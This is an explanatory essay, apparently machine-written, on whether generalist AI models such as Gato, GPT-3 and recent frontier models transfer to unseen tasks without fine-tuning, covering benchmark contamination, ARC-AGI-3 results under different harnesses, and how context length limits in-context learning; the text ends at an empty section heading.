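# Generalist AI models on unseen tasks: transfer without fine-tuning, and the limits set by context length

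## Generalist models and the ways to give them a new task

A generalist model is a single neural network, with one set of weights, trained on many tasks and often on several kinds of data. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they determine what the network does with any input. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example, DeepMind's Gato, which uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. At the time, researchers working on control problems far more often reused one network design and trained separate weights for each task.

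Sharing weights means not having to build a separate network for every task, but the larger hope is that a network trained on hundreds of tasks will need very little instruction or training for the next one. In all of Gato's block-stacking data, the robot arm put a red block on a blue one. One of its tests was to put the blue block on the green one instead. The arm, cameras and basic movements were the same, but the goal was new and the blocks had slightly unfamiliar shapes. A user can give the robot a task like this by describing it, demonstrating it, or training the network further.

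### One sequence of tokens

Nearly all current generalist models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In text, a token is a word or part of one. For Anthropic's Claude language models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Other kinds of data must first be converted into tokens, and Gato's method is easy to follow.

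Its text vocabulary has 32,000 word pieces, numbered from 0. A picture is split into a grid of squares, 16 pixels on a side, which enter the sequence row by row, so an image of 128 by 128 pixels takes up 64 places. A button press on a game controller is already a whole number. Joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so the software scales each one to a value between -1 and 1 and sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000, right after the text vocabulary. A joint reading scaled to 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. In each timestep (one observe-and-act step), the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. The timesteps of an episode (one complete attempt at the task) follow each other in order, so the model receives an episode as a single sequence, as it does a paragraph of English.

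The network's job is to give a probability to every possible next token, considering the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole sequence. For $n$ tokens, with $x_t$ as the token in place $t$ and $w$ as the weights, that is

$$P_w(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_w(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Gato was trained to predict only text and action tokens, with images and sensor readings serving as input. To control a robot, the network produces the tokens of one action, software converts them into motor commands, and the arm moves. The new camera image then goes on the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats.

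Pretraining is this same procedure over a large, mixed collection of data, before anyone has a particular use in mind. Gato's covered 604 tasks, and every training batch mixed games, robot recordings, web text and captioned pictures. For a quarter of the sequences, the developers put part of another episode of the same task in front, and the network had to work out from it what kind of thing came next. They did not add task labels. Language models get a similar exercise without anyone arranging it. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they point out that a single stretch of such text sometimes contains the same small task several times, so the earlier instances help to predict the later ones.

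The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can attend to at once, and the instructions, examples, current input and output must all fit within it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the data the model was trained on. Gato's window held 1,024 tokens and GPT-3's held 2,048. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. The window is limited mainly because of the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones.

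### Telling, showing and retraining

The easiest way to get a model to put the blue object on the green one is to ask for it. This is the zero-shot case, in which the model receives a one-sentence instruction and no examples. Anything the model has learned about gripping, lifting and placing is in its weights, and the new goal takes up only a handful of tokens in the context window. When the session ends, the instruction is gone and the weights are unchanged.

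A written instruction can give a robot a new task only if the model's weights already connect words to movements. A robot trained only to put a red object on a blue one doesn't need to learn that connection, because the right action is the same whatever the instruction. Something similar happens with vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for the same design trained with them. The scene alone indicated what to do. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness test for such models, changed the target object in the instruction but left the scene alone, the robots still did the original task. A policy in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) did so even when the instruction was a string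 of meaningless characters.

Some of those models do respond to language. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), the instruction made a difference, but only by selecting which memorised movement to replay. The proposed remedy is training data in which the same instruction calls for different actions in different scenes. All this evidence comes from robots whose training scenes were narrow and much like the test scenes, so it may be too pessimistic about models with broader training. Still, if told to "stack the blue block on the green block", the arm in the example would probably put the red block on the blue one again.

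To show the model a task, somebody steers the arm through it once and records the camera images and motor commands. This recording goes into the context window ahead of the current camera image. The model then continues the sequence, as it always does, and if the sequence begins with putting blue on green, a good continuation does the same. This is called in-context learning, which means that examples or experience in the window improve performance on the task while the weights stay unchanged. With only a few examples it is called few-shot learning, and with hundreds or more, many-shot learning.

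Generalist AI, a robotics company, tried this with a model it announced in August 2026. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% average success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The company also points out that some physical actions, such as seating two Lego bricks exactly, are far easier to demonstrate than to describe.

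So the set-up takes seconds of a person's time, but the examples take up space in the window every time the model uses them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists forgetfulness as a disadvantage of the method. Because the weights don't change, everything the model picked up from the examples is gone by the next call unless the examples are in that prompt too. But the recorded examples can be kept on a disk for years. Anthropic's products do something similar for ordinary conversation, where Claude writes notes in one session and the software inserts them at the start of the next. A robot can do much the same with demonstrations. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that keeps a small store of recorded demonstrations, looks up the four recorded moments most similar to the current scene, and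 puts them in the input at each step.

The remaining option is to change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on examples of the new task. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking the blue block on the green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. The real arm then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 1 attempt in 200, which suggests that much of Gato's success came from its earlier training. That network usually reached for the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

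Fine-tuning stores what a model learns about a new task in its weights, so the learning persists after the session ends and the context window stays free for the current job. It requires demonstrations and a training run, and it produces a second version of the model that someone has to store and check, because training on a narrow set of examples can change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

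The amount of data and training needed for fine-tuning varies widely. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that a language task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. GEN-1.5 needed about 50 demonstrations, five minutes of data, and ten gradient steps. Each gradient step updates the weights once, using a batch of examples. The model's average success rose to 83%, while its weights changed by less than 0.15%. When the weights change this little, the distinction between showing a model examples and retraining it becomes less clear.

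Retraining also requires access to the weights or to a service that will adjust them, which many users of the strongest commercial models lack. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its standard API. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted on the company's forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Users without this access have to give the model a new task through its context window.

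### GPT-3 and the examples that fit

Before GPT-3, the standard approach in language processing was to pretrain a network on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a new labelled dataset for each task. An earlier attempt to skip fine-tuning had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues guessed that the problem was scale. They trained GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any comparable model, and did not fine-tune it. They tested it with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its context window.

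On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. The best fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up scored 60.5%. Examples helped much more on WebQuestions, another question set, where GPT-3 rose from 14.4% to 25.3% to 41.5% across the same three settings, a little short of the 44.7% for fine-tuning. On Natural Questions GPT-3 reached 29.9%, behind the fine-tuned 36.6%, and on some tests of reading comprehension and of inference between sentences it did badly even with examples. GPT-3 had not overtaken fine-tuning in general, but it often came close with no training run and a few dozen examples, which made fine-tuning look laborious by comparison.

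The gap between the scores with and without examples often widened as the models got bigger, across eight sizes from 125 million weights upwards, so there was reason to expect more from the next generation. In-context learning also takes almost no effort from the user, who, as van Duijn and colleagues remark, can do it from a phone on a model that runs in somebody else's data centre.

The role of the examples is less clear than the scores. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues explain that a language model cannot tell that the test requires exactly one word, since many longer continuations are just as sensible, and that a few examples make this clear. On that account, the examples showed GPT-3 which of its abilities to use and in what format, rather than teaching it anything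 about reading. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns new tasks from its input or recognises ones it met in training. The same doubt applies to the robot arm, where a demonstration of blue on green might teach it something or only point to a skill it already had.

The context window limited in-context learning from the beginning. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples because that is how many fit into 2,048 tokens, which leaves about 20 to 200 tokens for each. A fine-tuning set of a thousand examples would have had only two tokens per example. Current language models have much larger windows than the few thousand tokens van Duijn and colleagues describe in their textbook, so their conclusion that in-context learning can only ever be few-shot rests on an outdated premise. With examples the size of those given to GPT-3, a million tokens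 would hold 5,000 to 50,000, about as many as people used to collect for fine-tuning. That many examples may not help, since even in 2020 more were usually but not always better. In robotics, space is still tight because one demonstration can run to thousands of tokens.

The first question is whether generalist models with frozen weights can transfer to tasks missing from their training, and if so, whether they can handle new objects, goals, skills or robot bodies. The second is how much this transfer depends on context length. If people have to fine-tune because context windows are short, then windows several hundred times longer should have made fine-tuning largely unnecessary, at least where the examples are short enough to fit.

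## What makes a task unseen, and how models do without examples

Whether a generalist model can do a task missing from its training depends a good deal on what was missing. When a robot company advertises success on "unseen tasks", it may mean picking up a mug in an unfamiliar colour, or making a movement that no robot in the training data made. A model that can handle the unfamiliar mug may still be unable to make the new movement.

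The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known task, such as a photograph nobody has captioned before, but the line between a new instance and a new task can be unclear. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so the model cannot have memorized most of its answers from that text. With examples in the input, it got 80.2% of these sums right. It got every two-digit sum right, but only about a quarter of the four-digit sums and a tenth of the five-digit ones. A person who knows how to carry would treat a five-digit sum as another instance of the same task, but for GPT-3 it was apparently a different task.

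A task can also combine a known goal with new objects, as when a robot that has stacked blocks has to stack tins. How different an object looks is a poor guide to how hard it will be to handle. A striped block may cause no trouble, while a lead-filled block that looks the same on camera as an ordinary one may slip out of every grip the robot has learned.

A task can also be unseen because it combines known skills in a new way. Suppose a robot has opened drawers in some recordings and picked up cups in others, and someone tells it to put the cup in the drawer. It has practised both skills, but never going from one to the other. In the cup recordings, the arm may always have started from a clear table, and now an open drawer blocks its usual path.

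A new skill is a movement or procedure that the training data does not contain. Whether a skill counts as new depends partly on how finely the skills in the training data are divided. Opening a jar is a new skill for a model trained without jars, but it can also be described as gripping and turning the wrist, both of which the model has practised. At the finest level, everything a robot arm does is a combination of small joint movements.

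Finally, the environment itself may follow unstated rules, as in a game with no manual or an unfamiliar piece of software. The model has to act to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. Environments are tricky when only the rules are new. Chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start looks almost exactly like the standard game, but habits from ordinary chess lead to wrong answers.

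### Tests that only look new

Language models train on much of the public web, which also contains many of the tests used to evaluate them. Researchers call this overlap contamination. GPT-3's developers tried to filter test material out of the training text, but a bug in the filter let much of it through. They then flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text. For a quarter of the tests, this flagged more than half of the items. Removing the flagged items usually changed GPT-3's score very little, and for several reading tests the training text contained only the background passages, without the questions or answers.

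Near-duplicates are harder to detect than exact copies. The same search found 132 Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, that appeared in the training text with a different layout from the test's. Robot test scenes can also be near-duplicates of training scenes, which is how the tabletop robots could ignore their instructions and still score well.

A test can also fail to be new when the training data contains enough similar items, even if none of the test's own items have leaked. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private, so memorising solved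 puzzles should be useless. But *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a way around this. A developer has a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the answers with a program, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, any private puzzle is bound to be similar to one the model has practised.

The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as arrays of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the ARC colour code. This shows that ARC material was well represented in training, but not that the private puzzles leaked. A result from December 2026 gives some idea of how far narrow practice can go. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network trained from scratch,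 with only 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, although GPT-3 was over two thousand times larger.

An open problem is one kind of test item whose solution cannot have leaked into training data. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Levent Alpöge produced one working with Claude. But the proof is little evidence of how a model performs in unfamiliar fields, because in mathematics a model has read most of the relevant literature and can check its own steps.

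### Holding out a whole kind of task

A developer who controls the training data can deliberately leave out tasks related to the test task. Two groups did this in 2021 to test instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on many tasks phrased as written instructions, in the hope that it will follow instructions for other tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task. For each evaluation, they trained a model without any data from the cluster being tested. When they tested inference, meaning deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrasing cluster because the two kinds of task are closely related.

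FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion weights, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any examples. GPT-3 did badly at inference between sentences, averaging about 43% without examples and 53% with them, while FLAN reached 56% without any. Here, tuning on other kinds of task helped slightly more than a few examples of the task itself. But in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning worsened performance on tasks left out of the tuning.

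Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a model called T0 with four kinds of task held out. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, though it had only 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many. It was not much bigger than the FLAN models that instruction tuning had harmed, so size alone can't determine whether instruction tuning helps. Instruction tuning is now a routine step in building chat models, which is a large part of why people expect a model to attempt whatever they type.

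### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Researchers outside the companies cannot keep a task out of a commercial model's training data, but they can change the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered one assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. Addition moved from base 10 to bases such as 9 and 11, Python programs counted list positions from one instead of zero, and knights and bishops swapped places in chess. The altered tasks require much the same reasoning steps but appear far less often in training text, so a model that has learned the general procedure should perform almost as well on them.

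The models they tested, including GPT-4, did better than chance on the altered versions but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. To check that a model had understood the new condition, the researchers also asked it a simple question under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. Two results suggest that the models' performance depended heavily on familiarity. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. Worked examples in the input also narrowed the gap between the original and altered versions but did not close it.

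Those models predate the ones that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the first of these reasoning models on 279 hard competition problems, edited so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini dropped by about 16 percentage points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. Edited problems can be harder, which would lower scores even without recitation, so the drop is an upper limit on how much was recitation. Newer models have long overtaken those in both studies, and the altered problems are still math problems, a familiar kind of task. A sharper test needs an environment in which the model has no familiar task to fall back on.

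### ARC-AGI-3

The third ARC-AGI test, released in March 2026, is an attempt to build such environments. It consists of 135 small video games that a studio made by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. At launch, the model received little more instruction than that it was playing a game and "your goal is to win". The test is therefore zero-shot, though the model can learn within the game from the results of its moves.

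The games' designers allowed only knowledge that people acquire very early in life, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things move with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers, or pictures of things like keys or flowers, and colors don't have conventional meanings, such as green for "go". Even the games' names are four-character codes, so they give no hints. To check that two games differed, the studio asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

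Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its own competition. It designed the hidden games to share very few mechanics with the public ones.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a typical successful human finished a level in $h$ actions on first meeting it, and the model took $a$, the model's score for the level is

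$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap a little above the human level, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. One that needs ten times as many would get 1%, except that the foundation ends an attempt at five times the human count to save money. Later levels weigh more, and in a game of five levels the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15. A model that completed only the tutorial of every such game, at human speed, would therefore score 6.7%.

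The four models on the leaderboard at launch scored far less than that. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. They usually either failed to finish even the tutorials or took several times as many moves as a person.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game has human solvers, though any one person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level also leaves out everyone who got stuck on it. The baseline is a fair standard for what people can do, but it somewhat overstates how well the average player does.

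The foundation, which publishes as ARC Prize, then reviewed 160 recorded games played by the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common failure is that a model notices what a key does but never uses it in a plan. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the displayed pattern, and scored zero.

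The models also kept mistaking the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout and tried out theories from Tetris, Frogger and Pong on others. As with chess, a surface resemblance triggered the wrong habits. A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves with a false idea of what clicking did, carried that idea into the second level and never recovered.

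### The adapter

A harness is the program that runs a model through a test. It sends the model the current state, collects the reply and controls what the model sees next. Before replying, current models write long reasoning that their developers keep hidden. The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3 because the official one discarded this reasoning after every action. It did carry the visible reply from one move to the next, so a model could leave itself notes.

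GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions in July 2026, and OpenAI objected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested the model with retained reasoning, which keeps its hidden text available on the next move, and compaction, which summarises the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off. With both switched on, the model solved all six levels of cd82, a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

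By September, ARC Prize was reporting results with both the standard harness described above and a provider adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning between calls and uses the developer's compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a human participant attempted.

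The scores of the strongest models in the autumn of 2026 follow the same pattern.

| Model | Date listed | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The headline figures on ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, are adapter scores. Faisal gives both the adapter and standard scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The headline scores of the other two November models, 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, must also come from the adapter, because the best standard score of any model is Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The choice of harness also changes the ranking, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 with the adapter but lower without it.

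These gaps of 16 to 48 points bear directly on context length. Both columns use the same weights and the same maximum input length, but they differ in which tokens are still in context when the model chooses its next move. With the standard harness, a model that has just worked out why a door opened keeps only what it wrote in its visible reply and has to reconstruct the rest from the grid. ARC Prize found that, in the games both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. The model did better with less text because it did not have to redo its reasoning.

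The effect of the reasoning setting supports this reading. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, but it scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning. That setting may have beaten low effort because a model with no hidden reasoning does any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

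The length of the context window still matters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell a window of 1,050,000 tokens would be full after about 256 frames. ARC Prize quotes a note that GPT-6 Astra wrote at frame 708 of a game, and a game that long would not fit unless the history were shortened. ARC Prize turned on retained reasoning and compaction together, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributed. The same models might have done about as well with neither, if the harness had stored the history outside the window and let them search it.

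ARC Prize believes a truly general system should succeed with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. That seems reasonable, and a common harness is the only fair way to compare developers. But human players kept their train of thought from one move to the next. The adapter scores are more direct evidence of whether frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar game from experience in the context window, and by November 2026 they showed that the strongest models could.

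### Did the developers train for it?

That answer holds only if the games were still unfamiliar, and there is reason to doubt that they were. The foundation released the first three games in July 2025, and anyone can now play 25 games for free. A company could generate thousands of imitations and train on them, as ARC Prize thinks happened with the grid puzzles. The best official score rose from 7.8% in early July to 99.9% in early September. Training on imitations would explain such a jump, but so would the adapter and a better model. Outsiders cannot settle the question because they cannot inspect the training data.

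Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain any data from the 55 games it runs through their servers, though it concedes that some leakage may happen over time. It also compares scores on the public and hidden games and treats a narrowing gap as a warning sign. That check requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself on this. The *ARC-AGI-3* report of April describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, whereas the current policy describes the public ones as harder than the set it uses for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which fits the April account better.

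Results from an older model provide some evidence against the objection. A team at Duke University, which had seen only three of the games, wrote a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search its own record of the game. On a version of a game the team had not seen, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. Opus 4.6 predates the March release, so it can hardly have practised on imitations of the full set. It could already learn at least some of these games, but the usual set-up did not show this. On another game, the model scored zero both with and without the harness. The foundation takes that as proof that a harness built around known games does not carry over to new ones.

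Zeng, Wang and colleagues took this approach further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and then use it to plan. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with unchanged weights, it scored 98.98% on the public games. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result, which raises the score slightly. The larger problem is that the public games are the weakest test of how models handle novelty. The foundation itself has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human games.

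If developers did train a model on similar games, it would still have to discover each hidden game's rules by playing. But working out an unexplained grid game would then be a known task, and each hidden game would be a new instance of it. Success would still show a useful ability, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model would do in an environment unlike any grid game. The test itself has a milder form of this limit because, as ARC Prize acknowledges, its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most settings where people would want a model to work.

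### The models that still fail

Several models from the same autumn score almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, although they do well on the older grid puzzles.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
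| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |

xAI's Grok 4.7 is only just out of this group, at 10.05%. Being recent is evidently not enough, and neither is coming from a leading company. Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared nine days after the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 72.44%. If practice on imitation games were all it took, Anthropic could presumably have given the smaller model the same practice, but it may have had no reason to bother.

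Much of the contrast between the two tests may come from how the solver gets evidence. A grid puzzle is a few-shot task because the solver infers a rule from worked examples. The games provide no examples, so the player has to produce them by choosing informative moves and remembering what happened. A model can be good at interpreting evidence but poor at collecting it. Dense practice on grid puzzles may also have inflated the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

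Some of these models may fail partly because of the harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up and a new one begins. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. No weights were updated on the test games, although one of the submissions used weights already trained with reinforcement learning. By the foundation's standards, this counts as a system built for the test because a person who knew the format designed the routine. The strongest commercial models now come up with much of that routine themselves.

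## Gato: the experiment that tied few-shot learning to context length

GPT-6 Astra can attend to about a thousand times as many tokens as Gato, which DeepMind released in May 2022. Reed and colleagues gave Gato's short context window as their reason for teaching it new tasks by fine-tuning instead of putting demonstrations in the prompt. They have good evidence that fine-tuning worked, but much weaker evidence that the short window made it necessary.

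Gato has 1.2 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. It could not be much larger, because it had to control a robot arm in real time. Of its 604 training tasks, 596 are control tasks and eight are collections of text or images. Most of the control recordings came from specialist agents, each trained by trial and error on one task or a group of related tasks. Reed and colleagues kept the episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score, and trained Gato to predict the specialist's next action, with no trial and error of its own.

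Many of these tasks share a body, a camera view and a set of controls, so Gato needed a way to tell them apart. A quarter of its training sequences therefore began with a prompt, an excerpt from another episode of the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of the episode, which often shows the goal, and half from random points.

In tests, the default prompt was the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, which filled Gato's context window. The end of a longer demonstration was therefore left out, and new observations would soon push out the beginning. To reduce this problem, Reed and colleagues added a memory from an earlier network, Transformer-XL, which stores the network's internal results for the preceding stretch of the sequence so that later tokens can use them. They found it helpful, although they had not used it in training.

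### Results without fine-tuning

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 100, for the specialist. Gato reached at least 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Averages for domains, or groups of tasks that share a simulator, ranged from 93.2 on BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a small grid world, to 26.3 on a set of simulated bodies that Gato controlled from camera images. It played 23 Atari games at least as well as an average human. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so sharing the weights with hundreds of other tasks reduced Atari performance, at least at this size.

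These scores measure how much of the specialists' skill fits into one network. They are not evidence about new tasks, because Gato had trained on all the tasks scored. One test on the real robot did use new objects, though the goal and the skill were familiar. With its weights frozen, Gato had to stack a red block on a blue one, using five sets of blocks whose shapes were missing from the training data. It succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for a network trained only for this job, though its rate varied from 24.5% to 76.5% between sets.

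### Four held-out tasks

For a harder test, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks from the pretraining set. In cartpole swing-up, a simulated cart moves back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright. In assembly, one of the simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, the arm fits a part onto a peg. In a task from DM Lab, a first-person 3D world, the agent has to collect green apples before gold ones. The fourth task is the Atari game *Boxing*. The pretraining set still contained tasks related to each of the four, including dozens of other Atari games.

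*A Generalist Agent* tests fine-tuning in this experiment, not prompting. The model was fine-tuned on sets of between 1 and 1,000 episodes, for 10,000 gradient steps each time. To find out which pretraining data helped, the paper compares four starting points: a network pretrained on everything, one pretrained only on data from the same domain as the new task, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights. Each pretrained variant needed its own training run, so the experiment used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million weights.

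| Held-out task | Best starting point | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Meta-World assembly | All data, narrowly ahead of same domain | Worse than random weights |
| DM Lab apples | Same domain already near the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Atari *Boxing* | Random weights | Worse than random weights |

Pretraining on related tasks helped in three of the four cases. Adding data from other domains improved results further on cartpole and slightly on assembly. Pretraining on text and images alone helped only on the DM Lab apple task, possibly because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so the network could use some of what it had learned from captioned photographs.

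On *Boxing*, the network with random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They did not test this, but earlier research had also found transfer between Atari games difficult, because the games' visuals, controls and strategies vary so much.

The scores on all four tasks are somewhat inflated. Every 100 steps during fine-tuning, Reed and colleagues let the network attempt the task ten times, and they reported the best smoothed result from the run. So even when the network was fine-tuned on a single demonstration, about 1,000 trial attempts helped to choose the stopping point. The comparisons between the four starting points are still fair because all were treated the same way, but a person with a real robot and one demonstration could not easily run that many trials.

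### Stacking blocks

Reed and colleagues also fine-tuned the full-size Gato on block stacking. For the unfamiliar shapes, they used recordings of a specialist agent stacking those same blocks. After fine-tuning on 10 episodes, Gato matched the specialist, both in simulation and on the real arm. It did best with 100 or 1,000 episodes, beating the specialist, and slightly worse with 5,000. In simulation, larger versions of Gato adapted from fewer episodes, and the smallest, with 79 million weights, was clearly worse than the others.

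An appendix compares different pretraining data for the same stacking task in simulation, using the version of Gato with 364 million weights. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall, and needed just one fine-tuning episode to match a strong specialist baseline. A network pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks in controlling simulated bodies, also beat the network pretrained on everything, both without fine-tuning and after a lot of it. So at this size, the breadth of Gato's training seems to have made it worse at stacking blocks.

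In Gato's best-known result on a new task, it stacked the blue block on the green one with 60% success, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. The gap shows that some kind of pretraining helped, but not that Gato needed 604 tasks. The obvious comparison is with a network pretrained only on stacking red on blue, but Reed and colleagues do not report one for this task. Gato also used 500 demonstrations, which is a lot for a method whose appeal is learning from a few.

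### The dispute over transfer

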